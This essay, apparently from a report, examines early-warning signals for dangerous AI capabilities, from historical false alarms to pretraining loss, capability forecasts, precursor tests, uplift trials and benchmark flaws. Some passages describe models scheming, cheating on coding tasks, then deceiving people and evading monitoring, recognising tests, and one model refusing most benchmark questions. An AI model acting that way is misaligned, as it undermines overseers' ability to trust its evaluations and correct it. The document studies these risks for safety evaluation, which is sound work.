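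Critics accused WHO of rushing to Phase 6 to enrich the manufacturers. The committee found no evidence of this and concluded that WHO had delayed the declaration until sustained spread in several regions was undeniable. But WHO had given people reasons to be suspicious. One of its web pages had described pandemics as causing "enormous numbers of deaths and illness", and staff changed such wording without notice or explanation. WHO also kept the names of its emergency advisers secret until the pandemic was over. Inside Story quotes two Canadian doctors who argued that WHO had dropped severity from its definition shortly before the appearance of a virus that met only the new definition. IP-Watch's *Committee Examines Undue Influence, Coordination in WHO Avian Flu Response* (2010) reports that WHO denied changing the definition.

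The committee also found that the scale had more stages than distinct responses. If two neighbouring levels call for the same actions, officials can spend days arguing over which one applies without affecting what anyone does. The committee suggested reducing the scale to three phases: baseline, alert and pandemic. It wanted to keep defining a pandemic by its spread but have health agencies measure severity separately. The agencies would use several indicators, such as hospital admissions and deaths, and state how uncertain each estimate was.

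A severity scale would not have solved the hardest problem in 2009, which was that countries had to order vaccine while the severity was still very uncertain. Some of the early figures were frightening. Among 899 hospital patients in Mexico, 58 became critically ill, and 41% of those, about 24 people, died. That was 2.7% of the hospital patients, which does not give the death rate among everyone infected. In August an advisory council to the US president described a scenario with 30,000 to 90,000 American deaths. The midpoint of that range was about five times the later estimate of the actual toll.

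The scale would have been useful afterwards, when governments could have used better figures to reduce their planned purchases. To do this, they would have needed contracts that let them order in stages or made the final purchase depend on severity as well as spread.

### How common false alarms are

The swine flu programme is one of only four false alarms that Hansen and Tickner confirmed in their review for the European Environment Agency. They searched the literature and interviewed experts for cases in which a government had supposedly regulated a danger that did not exist, then checked each of the 88 they found against scientific reviews.

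In about a third of the cases, the danger was real. Acid rain, for example, had damaged high-altitude forests in the eastern United States. In another third, the science was unsettled. The remaining cases included scares that never led to regulation, risks that critics had defined too narrowly, and measures that reduced one danger but created another.

Besides swine flu, the confirmed false alarms were a 1971 decision to plant extra maize in case a crop disease returned, a 1977 requirement for cancer warnings on the sweetener saccharin, and the long American reluctance to allow irradiated food.

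Hansen and Tickner's numbers don't fully support their conclusion that false alarms are rare and the fear of them is misplaced. They counted a case as a false alarm only if a government had acted and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" (67% or more) that the suspected danger was absent. They therefore put every unsettled case in another category. Among just the four false alarms and roughly 29 real dangers, about one case in eight was a false alarm, compared with one in 22 on the full list.

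The selection of cases matters even more, because most of the 88 came from a few publications by people who believed that governments regulate too much. The review is good evidence that those writers were often wrong about their own examples, but it can't show how often precaution fails. That would require a list of all precautionary measures, including the many that nobody wrote about, and nobody seems to have compiled one. Nor can the review show that false alarms are rarer than missed ones, since the agency's project also chose its missed alarms for the lessons they taught.

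The four cases are more informative about what makes a false alarm damaging. The saccharin rule required a label, which is cheap and easy to reverse. The refusal to allow irradiated food had little effect on consumers, because food producers could control germs in other ways. Mass vaccination, by contrast, could not be undone for people who had already been injected.

Mistakes also differ in how long they last. The end of the flu season showed that the swine flu alarm had been false. But when regulators withdrew permission to irradiate canned bacon in 1968, after studies found harm in animals, no date or event forced them to look again. They approved no new uses of food irradiation until the 1980s.

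### What false alarms do to later warnings

A false alarm can also make people ignore the next warning, an effect known as crying wolf. Tornado warnings are unusually well suited to measuring this effect because the United States issues many of them and records what happens after each one. About three-quarters are false alarms, meaning that no tornado touches down in the warned area during the warning period.

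*False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared casualties from American tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 in places with different false-alarm ratios, the share of warnings that proved false. After statistically controlling for other factors, a one-standard-deviation rise in the ratio, a fairly typical difference between places, was associated with 12% to 29% more expected deaths and 14% to 32% more injuries.

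The pattern held for ratios measured over larger and smaller areas and over longer and shorter periods. This makes a statistical fluke less likely, but it doesn't prove that people had stopped listening, because the study counted casualties and did not observe who took shelter. Places with many false alarms could also have storms that are harder to forecast and more dangerous in ways the model didn't account for.

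If the effect is real, the extra false alarms from a lower threshold make correct warnings less effective. Simmons and Sutter estimated that false alarms affect casualties about as much as warning time does, which suggested that forecasters could not save lives by accepting more false alarms to catch more tornadoes.

In 2017 The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* reported that US forecasters had instead moved toward fewer false alarms. Simmons told the paper that reducing false alarms had merit even if it meant missing some storms or giving less notice. That goes a little further than the 2009 result. If the two effects are about equal, fewer warnings should make little difference overall, unless forecasters can drop the false ones without losing many of the true ones.

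The same two economists had found that notice of up to about 15 minutes reduced tornado casualties, while longer notice was associated with more deaths than no warning. One possible reason is that people who wait a while without seeing a tornado decide the warning was false and leave their shelter. A warning that comes well before the danger may therefore need a follow-up.

### Warnings that gave people nothing to do

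In March 2002, six months after the September 11 attacks, the US government introduced a five-colour scale for the risk of terrorism, running from green (low) through blue, yellow and orange to red (severe). By 2009, yellow, meaning "elevated", had become the normal state. Travellers could not learn from a yellow or orange level where an attack might happen or how to prepare for it.

Schneier (2009), in *Modifying the Color-Coded Threat Alert System*, likened the public's reaction to the alerts to how Californians think about earthquakes, with short-term fear and long-term apathy. He argued that alerts that spread vague dread without giving people anything to do are ineffective and help terrorists spread fear.

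A government task force also found that year that the public was at best indifferent to the system and at worst showed "a disturbing lack of public confidence" in it, as quoted in Truthdig's *Terror Alerts Stuck on Yellow*. Its members disagreed about whether to scrap the colours, but the Homeland Security Advisory Council's *HSAC Meeting Minutes* (2009) record that they agreed the country still needed a separate alert system for terrorism.

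The task force proposed three levels instead of five, with blue as the normal level, and wanted officials to lower any raised alert within 15 days. An extract from its report in Security Debrief says the system had no staff of its own in a crisis. The report, written seven years after the system began, also calls for criteria for issuing an alert and a protocol for applying them to new information.

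The government dropped the colours in April 2011 and replaced them with what OODA Loop describes as a two-level system. Security Magazine's *Say Goodbye to Color-coded Terror Alerts* describes how officials now issue a detailed alert, with an end date, when they learn of a specific or credible threat. There is no longer a permanent national level that could stay at yellow indefinitely.

The Heritage Foundation's *National Terrorism Threat Level* says that the new system, together with other efforts, has improved national preparedness. That is plausible but hard to test, because large attacks are rare and the government never ran the two systems side by side. There is a stronger case for dropping the colours than for adopting any particular replacement.

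### Who sets the level

These systems are all designed so that experts read the evidence and set a level, and other people then decide what to do. Volcanologists have found this division hard to maintain. In the United States, they assign each monitored volcano one of four alert levels, from normal to warning, and local officials use these levels in deciding whether to close roads or evacuate towns.

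Fearnley (2013), in *Assigning a Volcano Alert Level*, interviewed people at five US volcano observatories between 2007 and 2009 about how scientists choose an alert level. She found that the science was often too uncertain to determine the level, so scientists consulted people locally and took social and political factors into account. A scientist who knows that raising the level will empty a town has to consider whether the evidence justifies an evacuation.

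Attaching a fixed action to each alarm level makes the response faster and more predictable, but it gives experts a reason to choose a level for the action it triggers. Outsiders then cannot tell whether the experts chose a low level because the signs were weak or because the response seemed too expensive. Fearnley favours bringing scientists and decision-makers together to agree on levels openly. Another remedy would be to publish the scientific assessment separately from the level, so that anyone can see when the two differ.

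In *Rational volcanic hazard forecasts and the use of volcanic alert levels*, Papale makes the more basic objection that such levels imply scientists can predict eruptions better than their knowledge of the volcano allows. A named level can hide a lot of doubt, as the phrase "strong possibility" did in Sencer's proposal.

### How far this applies to AI

The lesson that carries over best is to separate preparation from use. An AI developer can build and test a safeguard on weaker evidence than it would need before imposing that safeguard on every customer. But preparing early removes only the preparation time from the response. A stockpile of flu vaccine would have protected nobody until nurses had injected it. Similarly, if a finished safeguard takes two months to switch on, the trigger has to come at least two months before the danger.

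The WHO and terrorism reviews both support having fewer levels, each tied to different actions. Both reviews rest on expert judgement after things had gone badly, which is weaker evidence than the tornado figures. Still, a level that doesn't change what anyone does seems to have little use.

Expiry dates need more care when applied to AI. An alert about a terrorist plot can lapse because the information gets old and the plot may be over, but a model's dangerous ability does not fade with time, and users may even find ways to get more out of the model. An expiry date therefore makes more sense as a deadline for retesting the model than as a date when safeguards end.

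The evidence on false alarms is harder to apply. Simmons and Sutter's figures are for tornado casualties among the general public, and a company's safety staff or a regulator may respond differently to repeated warnings. AI developers also have far fewer warnings to learn from. If forecasters issue 1,000 warnings and 700 are false, they can be fairly confident that the long-run rate is between 67% and 73%. If a developer has had ten warnings and seven were false, the same calculation gives a range from about 35% to 93%. That range also assumes the ten warnings were alike, but they would probably concern different models and dangers.

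An AI developer may not know which of its warnings were false. A tornado warning has no effect on the tornado, so forecasters can check it against what happened. If a developer restricts a model after a worrying test and nobody then uses the model to make a weapon, the restriction may have worked or the danger may never have existed. To find out, the developer would have to keep testing the model after restricting it.

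Unlike volcanologists and weather services, an AI developer builds what it monitors, so it can stop building it. But it also chooses the tests, interprets the results and loses money if it raises the alarm. WHO's advisers came under suspicion over possible ties to industry, although the review committee found no sign that commercial interests had influenced WHO. An AI developer's commercial interest is obvious, so outsiders have good reason to want the developer to decide what counts as a warning before the test results arrive.

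## What counts as a precursor signal of a dangerous capability

A developer can choose among several kinds of evidence when deciding in advance what counts as a warning. Some evidence is available while a model is still in training, but it mostly tracks general ability and gives little idea of which danger is coming. Evidence that appears only after people have misused the model concerns a specific danger, but by then there may be no time left to prepare for it.

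### How well a model predicts text

The earliest evidence comes from pre-training, when a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a vast amount of text. To see how well it has learned, researchers show it text it has not met before and record the probability it gave to each token that actually came next. As Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains, they then take the negative natural logarithm of each probability and average the results. For *n* tokens with probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ:

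log-perplexity = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *n*

Researchers also call log-perplexity the pretraining loss. Perplexity is *e* raised to the log-perplexity, and lower values of either mean better prediction. A model that gave every correct token a 50% chance would have a log-perplexity of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, as if it were always choosing between two equally likely tokens.

Developers seldom publish these figures. OpenAI did so on 22 November 2026 in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, where its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argued that developers should use perplexity to compare their models and inform shared safety standards. He thinks surprising new abilities come mainly from better prediction.

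According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, and Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" between about 0.68 and 0.70. These figures correspond to an average probability (geometric mean) for the correct token of 37% for GPT-3.5, 40% for GPT-4, 47% for the mathematics model and about 50% for the range Pachocki is watching. Small differences per token compound over longer text, so the fall from 0.91 to 0.76 makes the correct text of a 100-token passage about three million times more probable.

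How much warning this gives depends on how fast the loss is falling. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted a trend to OpenAI's figures for METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. A developer with a loss of 0.76 would reach Pachocki's range in five to six months at the faster rate, or in about three years at the slower one.

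It isn't clear that the faster rate will last. In a forum comment, gw (2026, *gw's Shortform*) argues that OpenAI failed to scale up its pre-training for two years, then applied the research accumulated in that time all at once. That would produce a steep fall followed by a gentler one. The measurement may also be unreliable. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the curve's shape is an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits its test set is small.

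Even a perfect forecast of a model's loss would not show which dangerous capabilities the model will have. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes Pachocki as writing that he doesn't know what the new capabilities will be and that "we may not be testing for them today". In Ansoff's scheme this would be a sense of threat, which justifies watching more closely but is too vague to guide the choice of a particular safeguard.

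### What perplexity misses

Comparing companies is harder than following one company over time, because each has its own tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. Suppose two models give a passage the same overall probability, and the negative logarithm of that probability is 90. If one company's tokenizer cuts the passage into 100 tokens and the other's cuts it into 125, the models' log-perplexities are 0.90 and 0.72, although they predict equally well. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a naive comparison would make Anthropic's models look closer to any fixed limit. OpenAI staff replied that the adjustment is not hard, and dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens would remove most of the problem.

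The choice of test text also matters. OpenAI takes its text from its own codebase, and *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that each company uses its own data, so outsiders can compare the shapes of the curves but not their heights. To make the heights comparable, companies would have to agree on a common text and keep it out of everyone's training data.

A model's error also cannot fall below a certain floor, because some of what people write is unpredictable, and nobody knows where that floor is. On OpenAI's text, a fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would remove more than a third of the reducible error if the floor were 0.60, but only about an eighth if it were 0.30. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) lists this unknown floor among four difficulties that Pachocki himself acknowledges.

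Perplexity excludes everything a model learns after pre-training, which is the most serious difficulty with using it in an early-warning system. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, made this objection on 4 December 2026 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss curve and called loss "an excellent research tool", useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pre-training. But loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks such as coding and gets rewards for success.

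Kaplan compared OpenAI's losses with Anthropic's internal score for overall capability. The scores below appear in 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), a Chinese news report on his reply. The losses come from a post by 极客慢生活 (2026), in *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？*

| OpenAI model | Log-perplexity | Anthropic's capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.90 | 142.5 |
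| o3 | 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.88 | 137 |

The first three models predict text about equally well, but o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o. An alarm set at a loss of 0.89 would have gone off for GPT-4.5 but not for o3, the more capable model. Similarly, three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet had almost the same loss while their scores rose from 130 to 140.

Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how much open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, improve without a change in perplexity. Among reasoning models with the same perplexity, scores on a general capability index rose 52% as fast as at the open-weight frontier (95% confidence interval, 35% to 75%). So about half of the progress would have happened without any change in perplexity. Ivanov got similar results with code, web pages and other text, but is unsure whether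 the figure holds for the leading companies' closed models.

Perplexity can also exaggerate progress. When OpenAI's loss began to fall seven times faster, two broader capability indices showed no similar change in trend. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes METR's tentative explanation, that models differ in how well they use many tokens. Perplexity measures prediction of one token at a time, while solving a hard problem may take thousands.

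Kaplan's other two objections are to using loss as a limit on development, which Pachocki had also proposed. A developer could easily make its loss look worse without making the model less capable. And a limit on pre-training alone would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that depart from what people intended. Neither objection applies strongly to a company that watches its own loss for early warning, since it would only be misleading itself. Alongside the loss, Kaplan would track a finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

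### Forecasting when an ability will appear

A developer can also try to predict a particular ability from a trend. Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) did this for three tests of AI agents, including Cybench, a set of hacking challenges. It measured a model's general ability by its rating on a site where people vote between chatbots' answers. It predicted that rating from the model's release date, then predicted the model's test score from the rating, with separate forecasts for low and high elicitation.

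Test scores tend to follow an S-shaped curve, nearly flat at first, then steep, then flat again near 100%. This makes early warning difficult. If successive models score 1%, 2% and 3% on a hacking test, a curve that turns upwards next year fits those scores about as well as one that turns upwards three years later. Evaluators can't tell which curve is right until the steep part has begun.

Individual scores are also harder to forecast than the loss, because they depend on how the model divides probability among the wrong answers, which doesn't affect the loss on the right answer. On a multiple-choice question, a model might give the right answer a probability of 40% and the nearest wrong one 30%. If a bigger model gives them 45% and 50%, its loss on the right answer is lower, but it gets the question wrong.

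Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, tried to predict more precisely when an ability would appear in a single training run. The ability was induction, in which a model detects that a sequence has occurred before and continues it the same way. Earlier research had shown that a simpler component, which links each token to the one before it, forms first. Howe set an alarm to go off when that component reached a fixed strength.

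He trained 30 very small models that differed only in their random starting points. Induction appeared after 5,650 to 7,400 training steps, and the alarm came a median of 975 steps earlier, or about 15% of the run. An alarm based on the training loss ranked the runs just as accurately, but its median lead was only 50 steps, so it was detecting the change as it happened.

To measure false alarms, Howe also trained 15 models that could never learn induction. Ten were trained on text with no repetition, and five had too few layers. None set off the alarm. Without changing the rule, he then tested it on new runs with a different model size or a different artificial language. The true date fell within the predicted interval in 10 of 10 runs for the new size and 9 of 10 for the new language, again with no false alarms.

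Howe next designed a language to make his own rule fail. In it, the simple component was useful on its own, so it formed even in models that could not learn induction. The rule gave a false alarm in all ten of those models. A stricter rule, which also required early signs of the behaviour itself, gave no false alarms in those models or in the ten trained on the first language without repetition. With only 20 runs, though, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 14% at 95% confidence.

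The delay between alarm and ability was not fixed either. Halving the learning rate, which controls how much a model changes at each step, more than doubled the delay. The alarm did come at a fairly constant proportion of the steps before the ability appeared, typically 84% over 80 runs, so an alarm at step 10,000 would suggest induction at around step 11,900.

Howe limits his claims to small models and to named abilities whose internal precursors researchers already know. For a frontier model, that excludes most of what a safety team would want to predict. Nobody has identified the component that must form before a model can advise on a weapon, and a company cannot train dozens of copies of its largest model to count false alarms. Howe also examined seven public sets of larger models and found that the component formed before the ability in each model family, but each set has only one run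 per configuration, too few to test forecasts for individual runs. The lead time is also modest, since 15% of a three-month pre-training run is about two weeks.

### Abilities that a larger ability requires

When nobody can identify a component inside the model, testers can look for smaller skills in its behavior. Apollo Research's *Precursory Capabilities* (2025) proposes tracking skills that a model would need to perform a given harmful action. It arranges these skills in zones, from basic abilities to those just short of a "red line", and recommends that developers report each skill to government safety institutes as soon as they find it.

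Apollo's worked example is scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own aims while appearing to cooperate. The example is illustrative and does not list every step. A model could hardly scheme if it could not tell that people were monitoring it, or if it lost track of a plan after a few steps. Testers can look for each of these skills separately, and much earlier than they could catch a model scheming.

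Testing the components of a dangerous capability may give more warning than testing the whole. Suppose a harmful task has five independent steps, and the model must get all of them right. If its success rate on each step rises from 60% to 90%, its success rate on the whole task rises from about 8% to 59%. Testers who try only the full task see very little success and then a jump, while those who test the steps see steady improvement. Real models can retry a failed step, so the jump may come sooner than in this example.

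A model that lacks a truly necessary skill cannot do the harmful thing, but a model that has the skill may still lack the rest of what it needs. In a small example from Howe's artificial language, ten models developed the component but could never acquire the full ability. Many of the skills on any such list, such as long-term planning, are also ones customers pay for, so treating them as warning signs could flag every useful model and do little to identify the dangerous ones.

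It is also hard to show that a precursor skill is necessary, because a model might use a software tool to get around a missing skill, or a human accomplice might supply it. In its proposal, Apollo argues for finer tripwires but doesn't measure how long before a dangerous ability appears each one would trip. The best figures so far are Howe's, for induction, which is not a dangerous ability. In OLMo-2, a public language model, the component had formed after a billion tokens of training, when induction was still absent. Induction had appeared by the next available version, at 21 billion tokens.

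### Quick tests that models now pass

Once a model exists, developers can test it for knowledge and skills closely related to a dangerous capability. These proxy tests take days or weeks and, unlike perplexity, reflect what the model learned in reinforcement learning. The results reassured developers when models still failed the easy tests.

When Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, it explained that its models now pass most of the biology tests it can run quickly and easily, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk from a given model is low. But the tests alone do not show that the risk is high either. Anthropic called this situation the "zone of ambiguity". The company had expected its preset capability levels to be much clearer than they turned out to be.

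Near-perfect scores also make further progress hard to see. If one model answers 96 out of 100 questions correctly and its successor answers 98, the difference could easily be due to chance, yet the successor might be much better at the work the test is meant to represent. Scores provided a warning as they climbed through the middle of the range, but after that they add little information about the strongest models. The test remains useful for weaker models, whose failures are still informative.

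Developers respond by writing harder tests, but these usually need longer tasks and more expert time to mark, so they are no longer quick. The same problem affects tests of AI's ability to do AI research. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that this ability is both advancing fast and getting harder to measure.

Low scores may become less trustworthy too. Pachocki expects models in his 0.68 to 0.70 range to be better at recognising when someone is testing them. A developer that relied on a model's failures on tests to rule out danger would then have to show that the model had performed as well as it could.

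### Trials with people

An uplift trial, even on a harmless stand-in task, comes closer to measuring whether a model would help people cause harm. Researchers randomly assign participants to work with or without the model, so the two groups should otherwise be alike.

Anthropic supported an extensive trial of this kind in a wet lab, where people handle real materials instead of answering questions. It had hoped the trial would resolve the ambiguity, but it reports that the results remain ambiguous, especially because such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

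Even a well-run trial can easily be inconclusive when the task is hard. Suppose 9 of 100 novices with a model finish the task, compared with 6 of 100 without one. The success rate is 1.5 times as high with the model, but the 95% confidence interval for that ratio runs from about 0.55 to 4, so the model might have nearly halved novices' chances of finishing or quadrupled them. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between 6% and 9%, researchers would need about 1,200 people in each group, and few laboratories could train and supervise that many novices.

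A finding of "no significant difference" in such a trial doesn't show that the model is harmless, because the result is also compatible with a large effect. Researchers can learn more from the same participants by recording how far each one progressed, since nearly everyone completes some steps. But progress on the early steps matters less if the last step stops almost everybody.

Delay also affects what a trial's result shows about a company's newest model, because the trial may have tested an older one. Clear uplift from the older model is strong evidence that the newest one also provides uplift, since it is probably at least as helpful, but finding no uplift is only weak evidence that the newest model provides none.

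### Incidents and misuse

The last kind of evidence comes from models in use. Developers can monitor accounts for customers seeking help with attacks, and their own staff can report when a model misbehaves inside the company. A real incident removes doubt about whether success on a test carries over to real use. It gives no warning of the first harm, but it may come well before a worse one.

Minor incidents can be informative for that reason. 极客慢生活 describes Anthropic research from November 2025 in which models that had learned to cheat on programming tasks later deceived people and evaded monitoring, including in situations they had not trained on. 凤凰网科技 reports Anthropic's evidence that flaws in some of its training environments, the simulated tasks used in reinforcement learning, contributed to recent incidents. A developer that only patches the cheating might miss what it implies about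 the training.

Counts of misuse are difficult to interpret. If a company finds 40 suspicious accounts one month and 80 the next, misuse may have doubled, or a new filter may be catching twice as many. Most of the people behind these accounts will have tried something and failed, and some who succeeded could have done it with a search engine. Developers also see misuse only on their own service, not on copies of a model that people run from published weights.

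A clean record is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. A model that would lead to one catastrophe every five years on average would still have about an 82% chance of getting through its first year without one, and by then its developer would probably have replaced it.

### How much warning each signal gives

The lead times below are rough and assume that someone looks at the evidence as soon as it exists. The strength of a signal depends on how often harmless models produce the same result, not on how long its lead time is.

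| Signal | Lead time | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining loss | Five to six months from 0.76 to Pachocki's range at the 2026 rate; about three years at the earlier one | Does not identify the danger, and misses gains made after pre-training |
| Forecast from a trend across models | Months or longer, with growing error | Early scores fit many different curves |
| Precursor inside the model | About 15% of a training run, in very small models | Requires a known mechanism; untested on frontier models |
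| Component ability | Possibly months; nobody has measured it for a dangerous ability | The model may have the component and lack the rest |
| Quick proxy test | Days or weeks before release | The strongest models pass nearly all of them |
| Uplift trial | Often none for the model tested; some for its successors | Slow, with wide uncertainty when few participants succeed |
| Incident or misuse | None for the first harm; some for worse harm later | Many cases go unseen, and attempts are hard to tell from real uplift |

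## How to judge the strength of a signal

A likelihood ratio measures how strongly a test result should count as evidence. A model passes the test if it succeeds at the task, so a pass is the worrying result. The likelihood ratio of a pass is the share of dangerous models that pass (the sensitivity) divided by the share of harmless models that pass (the false-positive rate). This ratio is how many times more probable a pass is if the capability is present than if it is absent. The likelihood ratio of a fail is the share of dangerous models that fail divided by the share of harmless models that fail.

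Bayes' rule turns this ratio into a change of belief. It is simplest in terms of odds, the probability that the capability is present divided by the probability that it is absent:

odds after the result = odds before the result × likelihood ratio

### An invented example with two tests

All the figures in this example are invented. Before testing, a developer thinks there is a 10% chance, or odds of 1 to 9, that its model could guide a novice through making a weapon. On an easy test, 90% of dangerous models and 40% of harmless ones pass. A pass therefore has a likelihood ratio of 90/40, or 2.25, which raises the odds to 1 to 4 and the probability to 20%. A fail has a ratio of 10/60, or one sixth, which lowers the probability from 10% to about 2%.

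Suppose the model passes the first test, and the developer then tries a harder one that 60% of dangerous models and 5% of harmless ones pass. A dangerous model is 12 times as likely as a harmless one to pass this second test, so a pass raises the odds that the model is dangerous to 3 to 1, a probability of 75%. A dangerous model is only 0.42 times as likely to fail it (40% against 95%), so a fail lowers the probability to about 10%, roughly where it began.

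The same calculation is easier to follow with 1,000 imaginary models:

| Result | Dangerous models | Harmless models | Share that are dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before testing | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| Fail the easy test | 10 | 540 | 1.8% |
| Pass the easy test | 90 | 360 | 20% |
| Pass the easy test, fail the harder one | 36 | 342 | 9.5% |
| Pass both | 54 | 18 | 75% |

If the developer treats a model as safe when the probability that it is dangerous is below 5%, a fail on the easy test would have been enough. A pass removes that argument for safety but falls far short of showing that the model is dangerous, since four in five models that pass are harmless. This puts the developer in Anthropic's zone of ambiguity. Google DeepMind's *Evaluating frontier models for stealth and situational awareness* likewise treats failure on tests of the skills needed for scheming as strong evidence that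 a model could not scheme successfully.

### Proof of danger or proof of safety

A developer can wait for proof of danger before applying stronger safeguards (a rule-in standard), or apply them unless it can exclude the danger (a rule-out standard). Suppose the rule-in threshold is a 75% probability that the model is dangerous, and the rule-out threshold is 5%. A model that has passed only the easy test, and so has a 20% probability of being dangerous, gets no extra safeguards under the rule-in standard and the full set under the rule-out standard.

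The choice of standard determines who bears the consequences of uncertainty. Of the 450 models that pass the easy test, 90 are dangerous and 360 are harmless. Under the rule-in standard, developers would release the 90 dangerous models without extra safeguards, putting the public at risk. Under the rule-out standard, they would also have to add safeguards to the 360 harmless ones, burdening themselves and their customers. According to Bengio and colleagues, several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

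The two standards also require different tests. To show that a model is dangerous, a developer needs a test that harmless models rarely pass, like the harder one above. Showing that a model is safe requires a test that dangerous models rarely fail, but 40% of them fail the harder test. If a developer under the rule-out standard ran that test and its model failed, there would still be a 9.5% chance that the model was dangerous.

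Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, derives the threshold from the harm each error would do. If releasing an unsafe model is *L* times as harmful as an unnecessary delay, the developer should release only when the odds of danger are at most 1 to *L*. At a 20% probability of danger, release makes sense only if *L* is no more than four, which few people would accept for a weapon that could kill thousands. If *L* is 100, the probability must fall to about 1%, and even the fail on the easy test doesn't lower it that far. The formula considers only release or delay, though, and a developer usually has less disruptive steps available.

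### Where the two rates come from

Evaluators can estimate their procedure's sensitivity by running it on a positive control, a model they know has the capability. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their procedure detects the capability in them. Without that rate, nobody can tell how reassuring a negative result is.

Estimating the false-positive rate requires negative controls, which are models known to lack the capability, like those Howe trained to check his induction alarm. For a dangerous capability, an old, weak model is easy to find but not very useful as a negative control. Strong models that lack only the dangerous ability are much more useful, but they are hard to identify.

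An attack's high success rate on unsafe models is of little use without its success rate on safe ones. Kaur gives the example of an attack campaign that draws harmful output from 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. If the campaign fails against a model, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. If it instead worked on 85% of safe models, a failure would lower those odds by a factor of only 1.5.

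Detecting rare failures also requires very large tests. A model that gives a harmful answer once in 1,000 prompts has a 59% chance of giving none in a test of 520 prompts, the size of the widely used AdvBench set. Kaur calculates that evaluators would need about 3,000 prompts to bring that chance below 5%, and about 30,000 if the model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 prompts.

An alarm's error rates measured on one generation of models may not hold for the next. In experiments on small image-recognition models, Howe found that the alarm that best avoided false alarms under the original training method also failed worst when he changed the method.

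### Fails that come from weak elicitation

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has measured how much results depend on the number of tokens a model may use on each task. AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates how long a hacking task, measured in hours of skilled human work, models can complete 80% of the time. For the most advanced models, the estimate rose from about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens to about 14 hours with 50 million. In one simulated attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, no model finished with fewer than 30 million tokens.

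*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) compared up to 12 models on seven benchmarks and found that newer models usually gain more from a large inference budget. Testing with a fixed budget can therefore understate capabilities most for the newest models, which are the ones a developer is deciding about. *Frontier Lag* (2026) recounts that in METR's 2024 agent tests, differences in elicitation mattered much more than differences between versions of a model.

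Giving a model more tokens doesn't always raise its score. On a medical benchmark, the models AISI tested stopped improving within the usual token budget, and *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) found that a much larger budget barely helped one model on the Cybench hacking challenges. A sensible rule is to raise the token budget until the score stops rising, and to report the score as a lower bound if the money runs out first.

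Other failures have nothing to do with the model's ability. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) describes a cybersecurity test that limited answers to five tokens, although the service running GPT-5.4 required a limit of at least 16. The service rejected all 2,189 requests, the marking program graded the error messages as answers, and GPT-5.4 scored 0.3%. With the limit corrected, it scored 81.4%. Safeguards can also lower scores. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, Claude Fable 5 refused nearly all biology and cybersecurity questions in tests by the company Vals AI, which counted every refusal as a failure in one of its two sets of scores.

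Marking can also be wrong. OpenAI audited 138 coding benchmark tasks that its o3 model often failed and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them (*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026). It recommended a replacement benchmark, then withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* after estimating that about 30% of the replacement's tasks were broken too.

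Weak elicitation weakens evidence of safety more than evidence of danger. Suppose a small token budget means only 50% of dangerous models and 20% of harmless ones pass the easy test. A pass now raises the probability that a model is dangerous from 10% to 22%, about as before. But a fail lowers it only to 6.5%, instead of 1.8%, so the developer can no longer use a fail to get below 5%.

### Passes that come from memory

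*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) checked whether test questions had got into the training data of four models that had only been pre-trained. After each model answered a question, the researchers let it keep writing. Some models reproduced other questions from the same test word for word, along with the answers. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of the problems in one coding test, including a spelling mistake.

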